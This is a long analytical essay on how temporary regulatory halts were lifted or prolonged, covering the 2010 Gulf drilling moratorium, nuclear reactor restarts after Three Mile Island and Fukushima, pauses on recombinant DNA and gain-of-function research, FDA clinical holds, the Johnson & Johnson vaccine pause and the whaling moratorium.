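The government had also damaged its own case by implying in its safety report that the outside engineers who had reviewed the report supported the moratorium. Several of them said publicly that they did not.

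An appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's injunction, so on 12 July Salazar withdrew the first order and issued another, to run until 30 November. The new order applied to particular drilling technologies instead of water depths. The department estimated that it would affect 21 rigs, according to The Brad Blog's *Take Two*. Under the order, the offshore regulator was to collect evidence on safety and spill response from companies, experts and the public, which might show the conditions under which some drilling could restart (U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling*).

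In February 2011, Judge Martin Feldman held the Interior Department in contempt for reimposing the drilling halt. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2012 because his injunction had covered only the original May 2010 order. Drillers had won in court within weeks, but the win led to very little drilling.

Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October 2010, seven weeks early. BP had sealed its well in September, and the department had just announced two new safety rules. Salazar also faced political pressure. Congressional elections were three weeks away, and Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana was blocking the president's nominee for budget director in protest at the moratorium. The presidential commission, whose review had been the original reason for a six-month halt, did not publish its report until January 2011.

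### Why drilling did not resume in October

Companies still needed a permit for each well, and getting one had become harder. Under the new rules, a professional engineer had to certify parts of the well design, and an independent expert had to confirm that the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that seals a well in an emergency, could cut through the drill pipe. Companies also had to run a formal safety management programme, which had previously been voluntary. The regulator wanted proof that an applicant could contain a blowout on the seabed, and two industry groups did not have equipment for this ready until early 2011.

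Michael Bromwich, the head of the regulator, had said the first permits would come by the end of 2010, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *First deep-water oil drilling permit since Gulf oil spill plays it safe*. His agency, then called BOEMRE, announced the first one on 28 February 2011 (BOEMRE, 2011). The wait for the first permit after the moratorium ended was slightly longer than the moratorium itself, which had lasted about four and a half months.

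The permit covered only an existing well. Noble Energy had started it in April 2010 and plugged it two months later because of the moratorium, and could now drill around the plugs. The company attributed the approval to outside certification of well designs, tests of blowout preventers and its membership of one of the containment groups. Feldman may also have sped up the decision, since eleven days before the permit he had ordered the department to decide on five other applications within 30 days. His influence is hard to separate from that of the containment equipment, which became available in the same weeks.

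Critics of the government saw the delay as a continuation of the moratorium. In the *Hastings Statement on Approval of First Deepwater Drilling Permit* (2011), the chairman of the House Natural Resources Committee complained that the first permit had taken over four months from the official lift. In July 2011 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put deepwater permits at 71% below their historical average of 5.9 a month, according to doc.surf's *2010 United States deepwater drilling moratorium*. The complaint is partly fair, since the October lift did little for a company that could not get a permit until spring. But the government would have struggled to defend permits for companies that could not yet cap a blown-out well, the weakness the spill had exposed.

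The halt changed the regulator too. The Minerals Management Service had collected royalties from oil companies, leased them tracts of seabed and regulated their safety, so its income depended on the activity it was supposed to restrain. Salazar renamed it, moved the royalty work to a separate office in October 2010, and a year later divided the rest into one bureau for leasing and another for safety. The halt was lifted on conditions that have since changed, as the safety bureau tightened its rules on well control in 2016 and loosened some of them in 2019.

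### What the drilling moratorium cost

In 2010, the economist Joseph Mason, writing for a group that opposed the drilling moratorium, predicted that the Gulf region would lose billions of dollars in economic activity (Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010)). Forecasts of this kind typically start with the spending that a halt would remove and multiply it to account for the resulting losses in other businesses.

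The federal government's economists talked to rig operators and contractors and estimated a smaller effect, a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs around the Gulf. They thought most of the jobs would return when drilling resumed. They also acknowledged a weakness in their method, which compared the moratorium with normal drilling even though the spill would almost certainly have slowed drilling anyway.

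In *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, Aldy (2014) estimated the combined effect of the spill and the moratorium on jobs and wages. He could treat them as a sudden shock because nobody had expected either one. Employment and wages rose in Louisiana's coastal parishes, particularly the most oil-dependent ones.

This is good evidence that the predicted collapse did not happen, but it doesn't show that the moratorium itself did little economic harm. BP was paying for a huge cleanup at the time, and Aldy measured the net effect of the spill, the cleanup and the moratorium. A worker who lost a job on a supply boat might have found another one skimming oil. Without the cleanup money, the same moratorium could have done much more harm, and most halts don't coincide with tens of thousands of temporary jobs. His study also measured local employment, so it would not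 capture losses to shareholders elsewhere or delayed oil production.

### Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor

On 28 March 1979, the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The neighbouring Unit 1 was undamaged and already shut for refuelling. On 2 July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, ordered Unit 1 to stay shut, and it did not run again until October 1985.

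Much of the delay came from the commission's decision to require a public hearing before a restart. In 1979 it had let Rancho Seco, a Californian reactor from the same manufacturer, resume operating before a hearing. But at Three Mile Island the commission doubted the owner as well as the equipment, and it told a licensing board to examine whether Metropolitan Edison had the competence and staff to run Unit 1 while cleaning up Unit 2.

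The commission's tentative schedule gave the board slightly under a year, but the case took longer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) describes more than 155 days of hearings with 13 parties. The board first ruled on the company's management in August 1981, mostly in the company's favour. By then the commission's staff were investigating two senior operators for cheating in their licence exams, so the board reopened the hearing.

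A former operator had alleged that staff at Unit 2 falsified leak tests before the accident, and in 1984 a court convicted Metropolitan Edison after it pleaded guilty to one criminal count and no contest to six others. Questions also arose about whether the president of its parent company had misled a congressman about the accident.

Equipment damage, rather than hearings, caused some of the delay. In 1981 a corrosive chemical contaminated Unit 1's cooling water and badly damaged its steam generators, which took years to repair. Even with a quick and favourable ruling, the reactor might have run only briefly.

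In January 1982, a federal appeals court barred a restart until the NRC had studied the psychological stress it would cause nearby residents, according to *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a group that opposed the restart. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in April 1983. In a non-binding 1982 referendum, most voters in three nearby counties opposed the restart. The NRC said it had considered their concerns but could decide only on the grounds Congress had given it.

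By 1985 the company faced conditions that nobody would have drawn up from the equipment failure alone:

- With a few named exceptions, people who had operated or managed Unit 2 before the accident could not hold responsible jobs at Unit 1 without the commission's permission.
- The company had to keep outside directors on its board and a committee to watch over nuclear safety.
- It had to check how well its training worked by evaluating operators on the job.
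- It had to raise the reactor's power in steps approved by NRC staff, who would watch the plant more closely than usual.

The commission imposed the last condition because it worried about restarting a plant that the halt had kept idle for six years. It rejected a staff proposal for round-the-clock inspectors and a 25% limit on power.

The commissioners voted 4-1 for the restart on 29 May 1985, with two management questions still pending. They argued that the law obliged them to lift an emergency shutdown once they had resolved the concerns behind it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the restart, had told the commissioners that they were never prepared to consider "no" as an answer. The legal position gives this complaint some support, because if a shutdown has to end once the concerns behind it are resolved, the hearing is mainly about when and how to end it.

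James Asselstine, the dissenting commissioner, thought his colleagues had dealt with each scandal separately and missed the pattern. In 1984, the NRC's own staff had conceded that they would probably have opposed a restart if they had known during the original hearing how the old management had behaved. They accepted the new management because so many people had changed jobs. Asselstine also complained that the company had improved its training only under outside pressure and because more failures might delay the restart. The licensing board agreed that the improvements were substantial. Asselstine meant his complaint as a criticism, but it also suggests that the shutdown was useful leverage.

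Opponents then went to court again. An appeals court's stay kept the reactor shut from 7 June while the court heard the case, and the court later voted 10-2 against rehearing it (Los Angeles Times' *Power Plant Restart OKd*). On 2 October the Supreme Court refused to extend the stay, and operators restarted Unit 1 the next day. Tests took another three months. The reactor then ran until 2019, and its current owner, Constellation, is preparing to restart it as the Crane Clean Energy Center.

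### Japan's reactors return one at a time

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Reactors elsewhere in Japan went offline for the inspections that Japanese rules required about every 13 months, and local leaders would not agree to restart them. By May 2012 no reactor in the country was running, although nobody had ordered the whole fleet to shut. Two restarted that summer to prevent power shortages, then stopped again in 2013.

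Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. In July 2013 the authority introduced new standards on earthquakes, tsunamis, backup power and severe accidents, and applied them to existing plants. The first reactor to pass, Sendai 1, restarted in August 2015.

According to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan* (2026), 15 Japanese reactors had restarted by July 2026, and another 18 operable ones still needed permission to restart. Ten of the 18 had applied. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, so owners have permanently closed 21, including all ten at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. Some of the 21 were old and would have needed expensive work to meet the standards.

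The regulator has also refused approval, finding in 2024 that Tsuruga 2 did not meet the standards because an active fault runs under it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. In September 2026 the owner of the Hamaoka plant withdrew its application for two reactors after a scandal over falsified earthquake data, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

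Before restarting a reactor, a utility also needs the consent of the prefecture's governor and the host town's mayor. This requirement comes from custom and from agreements between utilities and local governments, not from the nuclear safety law. A governor has no clear legal power to block a restart, but no utility has been willing to go ahead after a governor refused.

This informal veto was especially important at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. All seven of its reactors had been offline since March 2012 (Proctor, 2026, *Reactor Restart Rekindling Japan's Nuclear Renaissance*). The regulator approved the safety design of Units 6 and 7 in December 2017, but security failures led it to bar TEPCO from moving fuel at the plant from 2021 until December 2023. The governor of Niigata, Hideyo Hanazumi, did not approve the restart until November 2025.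 Unit 6 restarted in January 2026 after almost 14 years and began commercial operation on 16 April, according to JAIF, a nuclear industry body.

Unit 7 is still shut. In February 2026 the U.S. Energy Information Administration (2026) gave 2029 or 2030 as its restart date. In November TEPCO delayed the restart by more than a year because the company was behind schedule on a facility to protect the reactor against terrorist attacks (Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026)). The new standards require this facility, though it addresses a different danger from the one that caused the halt.

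Reactors could have to stop again if they run out of room for their waste. The cooling pool at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's Unit 6 is 88% full, and the plant is one of three whose pools will fill up within about five years, according to Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*. Parliament has, however, loosened one of the limits it introduced after the accident, which capped a reactor's life at 40 years, with one extension of up to 20. Under a 2023 law, owners can leave out some of the years a reactor spent shut, so a reactor can now be more than 60 years old when it closes.

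### The gap between legal and practical lifting

In each of these cases a public body decided that an activity could restart, and then it didn't, for months or years.

| Halt | Main decision to allow restart | Restart | What caused the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deepwater drilling | October 2010 | First permit, February 2011 | New permit requirements |
| Three Mile Island 1 | May 1985 | October 1985 | A court stay |
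| Sendai 1 | September 2014 | August 2015 | Further approvals, local consent |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | December 2017 | January 2026 | A ban on moving fuel, further approvals, local consent |

The gap after the 737 MAX grounding came mostly from work on each plane, which airlines could plan and speed up, while the energy companies were mostly waiting for other people to decide. In practice, lifting the drilling moratorium changed the default from resuming to waiting. The moratorium had an end date, so it would have expired if the government did nothing. After Salazar lifted it, each company still needed a signed permit and could not drill until the government acted.

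A delay between the lifting of a halt and the restart of work is not always a hidden extension. Regulators may need to check each site, and at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa they found real security problems after approving the design. But an official gets credit for lifting a halt early even though a permit office can keep it going with little public comment.

### Germany and France respond to the same accident

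Germany's halt expired, but the reactors stayed off. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended for three months a recent extension of German reactors' operating lives. A day later, the government decided to shut the seven oldest of the country's 17 reactors while experts reviewed their safety. An eighth was already offline after a series of faults.

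The technical reviewers reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, and they did not call for immediate closures. A separate ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. The government followed the commission's recommendation, and on 30 June parliament voted to close the eight reactors permanently and the other nine in steps by 2022. The three-month shutdown orders expired in mid-June and the law did not take effect until August, but the owners did not restart the reactors in between. The last three German reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

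The moratorium had a weak legal basis. German courts later ruled that the order to shut the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because the state government had not given its owner, RWE, a proper hearing. In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. By then, reopening the plants was no longer an option.

France kept its 58 reactors running while it inspected them. The nuclear safety authority had the operators assess on paper how each plant would cope with extreme earthquakes, floods and the loss of power or cooling, and sent inspectors to the sites. In January 2012 it reported that no plant needed to shut immediately, but that all needed to be made more robust to keep running. It required a protected set of emergency equipment at each site, and the national utility, EDF, set up a rapid response force. France therefore made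 some of the same kinds of improvements as Japan without losing years of electricity from its reactors.

### Did politics before the accident decide the outcome?

One explanation for these differences is that existing politics shaped each country's response, and Fukushima only provided the occasion. Comparing Germany and France supports this. Neither had suffered the accident or found that its reactors were in immediate danger. But Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and had passed its first phase-out law in 2002. Merkel's coalition had postponed that phase-out only in late 2010, so in 2011 she was largely returning to an earlier policy. She also faced an important state election on 27 March, which her party lost to a coalition led by the Greens. In France, the main parties had long supported nuclear power, which produced about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

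Explaining Germany's phase-out by its older politics understates the role of the Fukushima accident, though. Without the accident, Germany would probably have kept the extension for at least a few more years, since the government had just put a lot of political effort into passing it. The older politics can explain why the pause turned into a phase-out, but not why the pause began in March 2011.

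Earlier politics explain Japan much less well. In 2010 its government planned to get about half of the country's electricity from nuclear power by 2030, and governments since December 2012 have wanted to restart the reactors. If earlier politics had decided the outcome, most reactors should have returned to service within a few years. They did not, because a nuclear disaster at home destroyed trust in the regulator and the utilities, and local leaders gained a veto that national politicians could not easily override.

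The type of reactor mattered too. Fukushima's were boiling water reactors, and no reactor of that type restarted in Japan until late 2024. Of the 15 reactors that have restarted there, 12 are pressurised water reactors, a different design. Owners of boiling water reactors had more to change and more people to convince. The accident explains this pattern quite easily, while pre-accident politics can't account for it.

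Dependence on nuclear power is another possible explanation, and it overlaps with politics. France got three-quarters of its electricity from reactors and could hardly have shut them all down for a review. But Japan got about 30% of its electricity from reactors, more than Germany did, and still replaced nearly all of it for years by burning imported fuel. Heavy dependence may rule out a general shutdown, but a moderately dependent country seems able to sustain one for much longer than its government would like.

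## How did pauses in biological research and drug trials end?

The halts on drilling and reactors followed accidents. Pauses in biological research have mostly been responses to feared accidents, so there was no failure to investigate or fix. Before work could resume, somebody had to decide how dangerous an experiment might be and what precautions would be enough. Drug regulators face similar uncertainty, but they halt trials so often that they have a routine, with written reasons and a deadline for the regulator's answer.

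### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the resulting DNA molecules from spreading. It had no end date and no legal force, but the letter also called for an international meeting, which gave scientists an occasion to end the halt.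 The meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues.

The roughly 140 people at Asilomar could not agree on how likely a disaster was, and nobody had the data to settle it, but they found it easier to agree on containment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead, with precautions matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as safety cabinets and sealed laboratories, and others were biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed on hold, including those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

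This let scientists resume an experiment by estimating its risk and working in a laboratory suited to that risk, without having to prove that the experiment was safe. If the estimate turned out to be wrong, they could move the experiment to a stricter or looser safety level without reconsidering whether to do it at all.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into binding conditions for its grants in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and banned some experiments. Some work had to wait until a safeguard was developed, as with the equipment for capping oil wells. At the time of Asilomar, nobody had a strain of bacteria weak enough for the riskier experiments, and NIH did not certify one until 1976.

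NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Experts at a 1977 workshop had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In a later test, scientists in a maximum-containment laboratory put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The 1974 letter had asked researchers not to do this kind of experiment, so they could collect some of the best evidence for loosening the rules only after the moratorium ended. This is a problem for any halt that is supposed to last until the risks are understood.

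The guidelines are still in force after 50 years, though they now restrict most of the original experiments less. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research" (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft policy would extend the rules to natural pathogens that cause human disease, according to a table of changes by NIH (2026).

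### Who set the terms at Asilomar?

Critics have objected from the start that researchers set their own terms at Asilomar, which people often cite as a model of responsible science, including for AI. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

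Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* argues that the conference participants partly wanted to prevent legislation, and that some later said they were relieved to have done so. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none.

The participants clearly had an interest in resuming, but this may not have made their terms too lax. The terms were later relaxed, which suggests they were stricter than necessary. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, provided a rough test of what outsiders would have decided. In July 1976 its city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for three months, and later extended the halt. The council appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the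 work proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977.

The board, made up mostly of lay people, reached nearly the same terms as the scientists. This is some evidence that the terms were reasonable, though the board started from the scientists' framework and might have reached different terms without it. The agreement also doesn't resolve Kennedy's complaint, which was about who had the right to decide.

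### The bird flu pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. A US advisory board asked journals to leave out the details of the teams' methods.

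On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They said they needed to explain the benefits of the research and its safety measures, and proposed an international forum to debate both. They also said governments and other organisations needed time to work out their policies.

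Sixty days was unlikely to be enough for this, and the letter did not specify who would judge whether it had happened. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended a longer pause with no fixed end. Both teams published their full results within a few months, after the advisory board changed its position, but the pause on new experiments continued and lasted a year and three days in total.

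The researchers ended the pause themselves in another letter on 23 January 2013. They argued that it had achieved its aims in some countries and was close to doing so in others. They said scientists could resume work wherever the authorities had set the conditions for doing it safely, but that those in the United States, or elsewhere and dependent on US funding, should keep waiting. Fouchier could therefore restart in the Netherlands with non-American money, and planned to do so within weeks.

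The wait for rules was short. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that the US government released two documents on research with H5N1 and other dangerous pathogens on 21 February. Under the new funding criteria, officials would support experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible only if, among other things, there was no safer way to answer the same question.

Ending the pause country by country prevented the slowest government from holding up the others. But it also meant that the most dangerous work was no longer paused worldwide, and a virus that escaped from a laboratory in a country with quick approvals would spread beyond its borders.

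### The first gain-of-function pause

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines a gain of function as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. The political argument is about a small part of gain-of-function research, the experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The halt followed "a handful of biosafety lapses" at federal laboratories, according to The Scientist's *dual-use research*. That summer a government laboratory had sent out anthrax samples that its staff had failed to kill, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved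 gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories did not make mistakes.

Agencies could exempt a project if it was urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause initially applied to 21 projects, and NIH let ten of them continue. Most of the halted work was on flu.

Officials also had to decide which new proposals fell under the pause. In 2016 an NIH committee considered a plan for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know accuses the committee of relying on assumptions and avoiding deeper checks. The group is a persistent critic of such research, but a halt with exemptions depends heavily on the people who decide which projects are exempt, and here they worked largely out of public view.

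The government had promised to use the pause to assess the risks and benefits and then write a policy. It took four steps:

1. A consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, produced a long risk assessment, first released in December 2015. It compared the risks of different experiments but could not say how likely an accident was in absolute terms, because the data on human error in laboratories were too poor.
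2. In May 2016 the government's biosecurity advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was worrying enough to need extra oversight.
3. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance on how agencies should review that work.
4. On 19 December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted a review framework, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

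The pause in government funding for risky mutant virus research lasted 38 months, about half of them after the advisory board had finished its work. After the pause ended, proposals to make viruses more dangerous would go through "an extra layer of review", The Verge reported in *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

As at Asilomar, nobody had shown that the research was safe. The government resumed funding because it had a procedure for reviewing projects case by case. That seems a reasonable way to end a halt when the risk is so hard to measure, provided the right projects reach the reviewers. By early 2021 the department's review panel had looked at only three projects. Supporters of the framework could conclude that few experiments were dangerous, while critics could conclude that funders were referring too few for review.

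### The second gain-of-function pause

The COVID-19 pandemic, and suspicions that it started in a laboratory, revived the argument. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued rules that would send more studies to special review, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

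The day before, President Trump signed an order that required their replacement and halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) quotes the White House as saying the pause would last until there was "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy". The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the new one applied to any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease.

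NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, and flagged another 172 for possible suspension, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on the disease. Most of the tuberculosis projects used standard techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics or evades the immune system. The group cited a Washington Post report that a senior NIH official had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list after the agency's reviewers had judged them safe. The group has an interest in getting the funding restored, but its objection to the suspensions looks strong, since tuberculosis is already widespread and studying drug resistance is very different from engineering a pandemic virus.

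The order gave the White House 120 days to produce the new policy. The White House missed the deadline, as Reason (2025) reported, and finished more than ten months late. Under an NIH notice quoted by the University of Maine, the suspensions would continue "at least until implementation" of the policy, so the delay automatically prolonged them.

The policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the government released it on 28 July. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides the paused research in two:

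- **Dangerous gain-of-function research** loses federal funding permanently. The definition covers seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the work could seriously harm society.
- **Potential gain-of-function research**, which might lead to one of those outcomes, can get funding after a new independent body has reviewed it and the funding agency has agreed.

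NIH's director called the ban the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). It does not yet cover privately funded research, but officials will explore ways to include it (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). At least for now, the second pause is leading to stricter rules than the first. The 2014 pause ended in extra review for a few experiments, while the 2025 pause is ending in a ban for some work and review for much more.

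It is not yet clear how strict the new US policy on risky pathogen research will be. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

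The pause continued after the policy was published. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the pause would end once agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body. Agencies had 90 days to create the body and 120 days to publish guidance for research institutions, which put the deadlines in October and November. But another passage of the policy gave them 180 days, until January 2027, to issue implementation guidance. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks changes in research rules, still listed the projects as paused, 18 months after the pause began. Even after the pause formally ends, each suspended project will need its own review before it can restart, much as oil companies needed individual permits after the drilling moratorium.

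### Clinical holds and the regulator's deadline

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one that has begun. It can cover the whole trial or only part of it, such as the highest dose. The FDA can impose one only on grounds listed in its regulations. For an early trial, these include an unreasonable risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. For later trials, the FDA can also impose a hold if the design clearly cannot answer the trial's question.

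The procedure runs like this:

1. The FDA tells the sponsor, usually a drug company, about the hold by phone or another quick method.
2. It sends a written explanation within 30 days.
3. The sponsor submits a complete response, one that deals with every issue the FDA raised.
4. The FDA has 30 days from receiving it to lift the hold, or to keep it and give reasons.

The requirement that the FDA put its objections in writing matters as much as the deadline. The sponsor then knows what it has to answer, and the agency would find it awkward to reject a good answer for an unrelated reason. The FDA can still raise new concerns if new evidence appears.

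The deadline applies to the regulator, whereas most of the halts described so far put all the time pressure on whoever wanted to resume. The effect of such a deadline can vary greatly depending on what happens if the agency misses it.

| Decision | Time allowed | If the deadline passes without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review of a new drug trial | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| FDA answer to a complete response | 30 days | The hold continues |
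| White House policy on gain-of-function research, 2025 | 120 days | The pause continues |
| Independent review of potential gain-of-function research | 90 days, "to the extent practicable" | The project gets no funding |

A new trial can start if the FDA does not respond in time, but a trial on hold cannot restart until the agency agrees, however late its response. The deadline for responding about a hold still helps, because the law entitles the sponsor to a reasoned answer and the FDA handles enough of these cases for others to judge its record. The White House's 120-day deadline had much less effect, probably because the government had set itself a one-off task and researchers bore the consequences of any delay.

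Letting a halt expire whenever the regulator is late would give the regulator a stronger incentive to decide on time, but it would be dangerous where the hazard is serious. It could also encourage a rushed agency to refuse by default to lift the halt. The FDA's arrangement for trials already on hold seems a sensible compromise, since it requires the agency to decide but leaves the outcome open.

Some holds still last a long time, because the FDA's deadline starts running only when the sponsor submits a complete response. A company may need months to run new animal tests or change how it makes the drug, and some give up. If all the trials of a drug stay on hold for a year or more, the FDA can classify the application as inactive.

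Regulators can also lift the same pause at different times. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials worldwide after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness. The British trial resumed within a week, but the FDA kept the American one on hold until 23 October, almost seven weeks after the pause began.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

Regulators follow a similar routine for products already in use, and it can move faster. On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that Americans stop using Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare combination of blood clots in the brain and low platelet counts, and one had died. Providers had given more than 6.8 million doses.

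The agencies wanted time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. The pause was a recommendation, but federal vaccination sites stopped using the vaccine immediately and the states followed.

The CDC's outside advisers met the next day and decided they needed more data. When they met again on 23 April, the agencies had confirmed 15 cases in nearly 8 million doses. All the patients were women, 13 of them were under 50, and three had died. For women aged 18 to 49, the rate was about seven cases per million doses. The advisers voted 10–4, with one abstention, to recommend the vaccine again for all adults. The agencies lifted the pause that evening and added a warning about the clots.

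The agencies lifted the pause even though the number of known cases had more than doubled during it, because they were weighing the risk against that of COVID-19 rather than requiring zero risk. COVID-19 was killing about 700 Americans a day, and by the second meeting the agencies had a usable estimate of both risks. Such estimates are rarely available for research pauses, because nobody can count the pandemics that an experiment has caused per million attempts.

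The pause was also easy to start because Johnson & Johnson's vaccine made up less than 5% of the doses given in the United States, and most people could get a different vaccine. Some doctors worried that the halt would put people off vaccination in general, a harm that is harder to measure.

The restrictions tightened after the pause ended. In December 2021 the CDC advised people to choose other vaccines where possible. By spring 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, and in May it limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another. The last American doses expired in May 2023, and in June the FDA withdrew the vaccine's authorisation at the company's request.

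## Which temporary halts were extended for decades or made permanent?

Biologists and drug regulators mostly ended their pauses by agreeing on a procedure for resuming. The International Whaling Commission has had a procedure for setting safe catch limits since 1994, but its halt on commercial whaling is still in force. California's bar on new nuclear plants, Switzerland's moratorium on growing genetically modified crops and England's halt on fracking are also still in force and officially temporary. New York no longer calls its fracking halt temporary.

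### How the whaling halt outlasted its scientific purpose

The International Whaling Commission adopted the moratorium in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. Changes to its binding rules need three-quarters of the votes cast, which in this case was 24. According to the commission's *The 'moratorium'*, members had struggled to agree on catch limits because the data were too uncertain for the method they were using. They also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The text they adopted, which promised a review by 1990, addressed only the scientific problem.

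The commission's scientific committee spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method of calculating catch limits that allows for large errors in population estimates and catch records. The procedure was so cautious that one committee member, cited in Morishita (2013), *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, thought almost all the world's fisheries would have to close if they had to meet the same standard.

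The committee unanimously recommended the procedure, but in 1993 the commission declined to adopt the finished version. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. He wrote that the commission's reasons had "nothing to do with science".

A year later the commission accepted the procedure, but the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) barred anyone from using it until members agreed on a wider scheme, with inspectors, observers and a way to keep total catches within the limits. This condition was justified because catch limits are of little use if whalers can lie about what they kill. The commission had recently learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches, which included substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales.

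*Whales for missiles* (Animal People, July 1994) described the International Whaling Commission as perhaps less than a year away from lifting its moratorium on commercial whaling.

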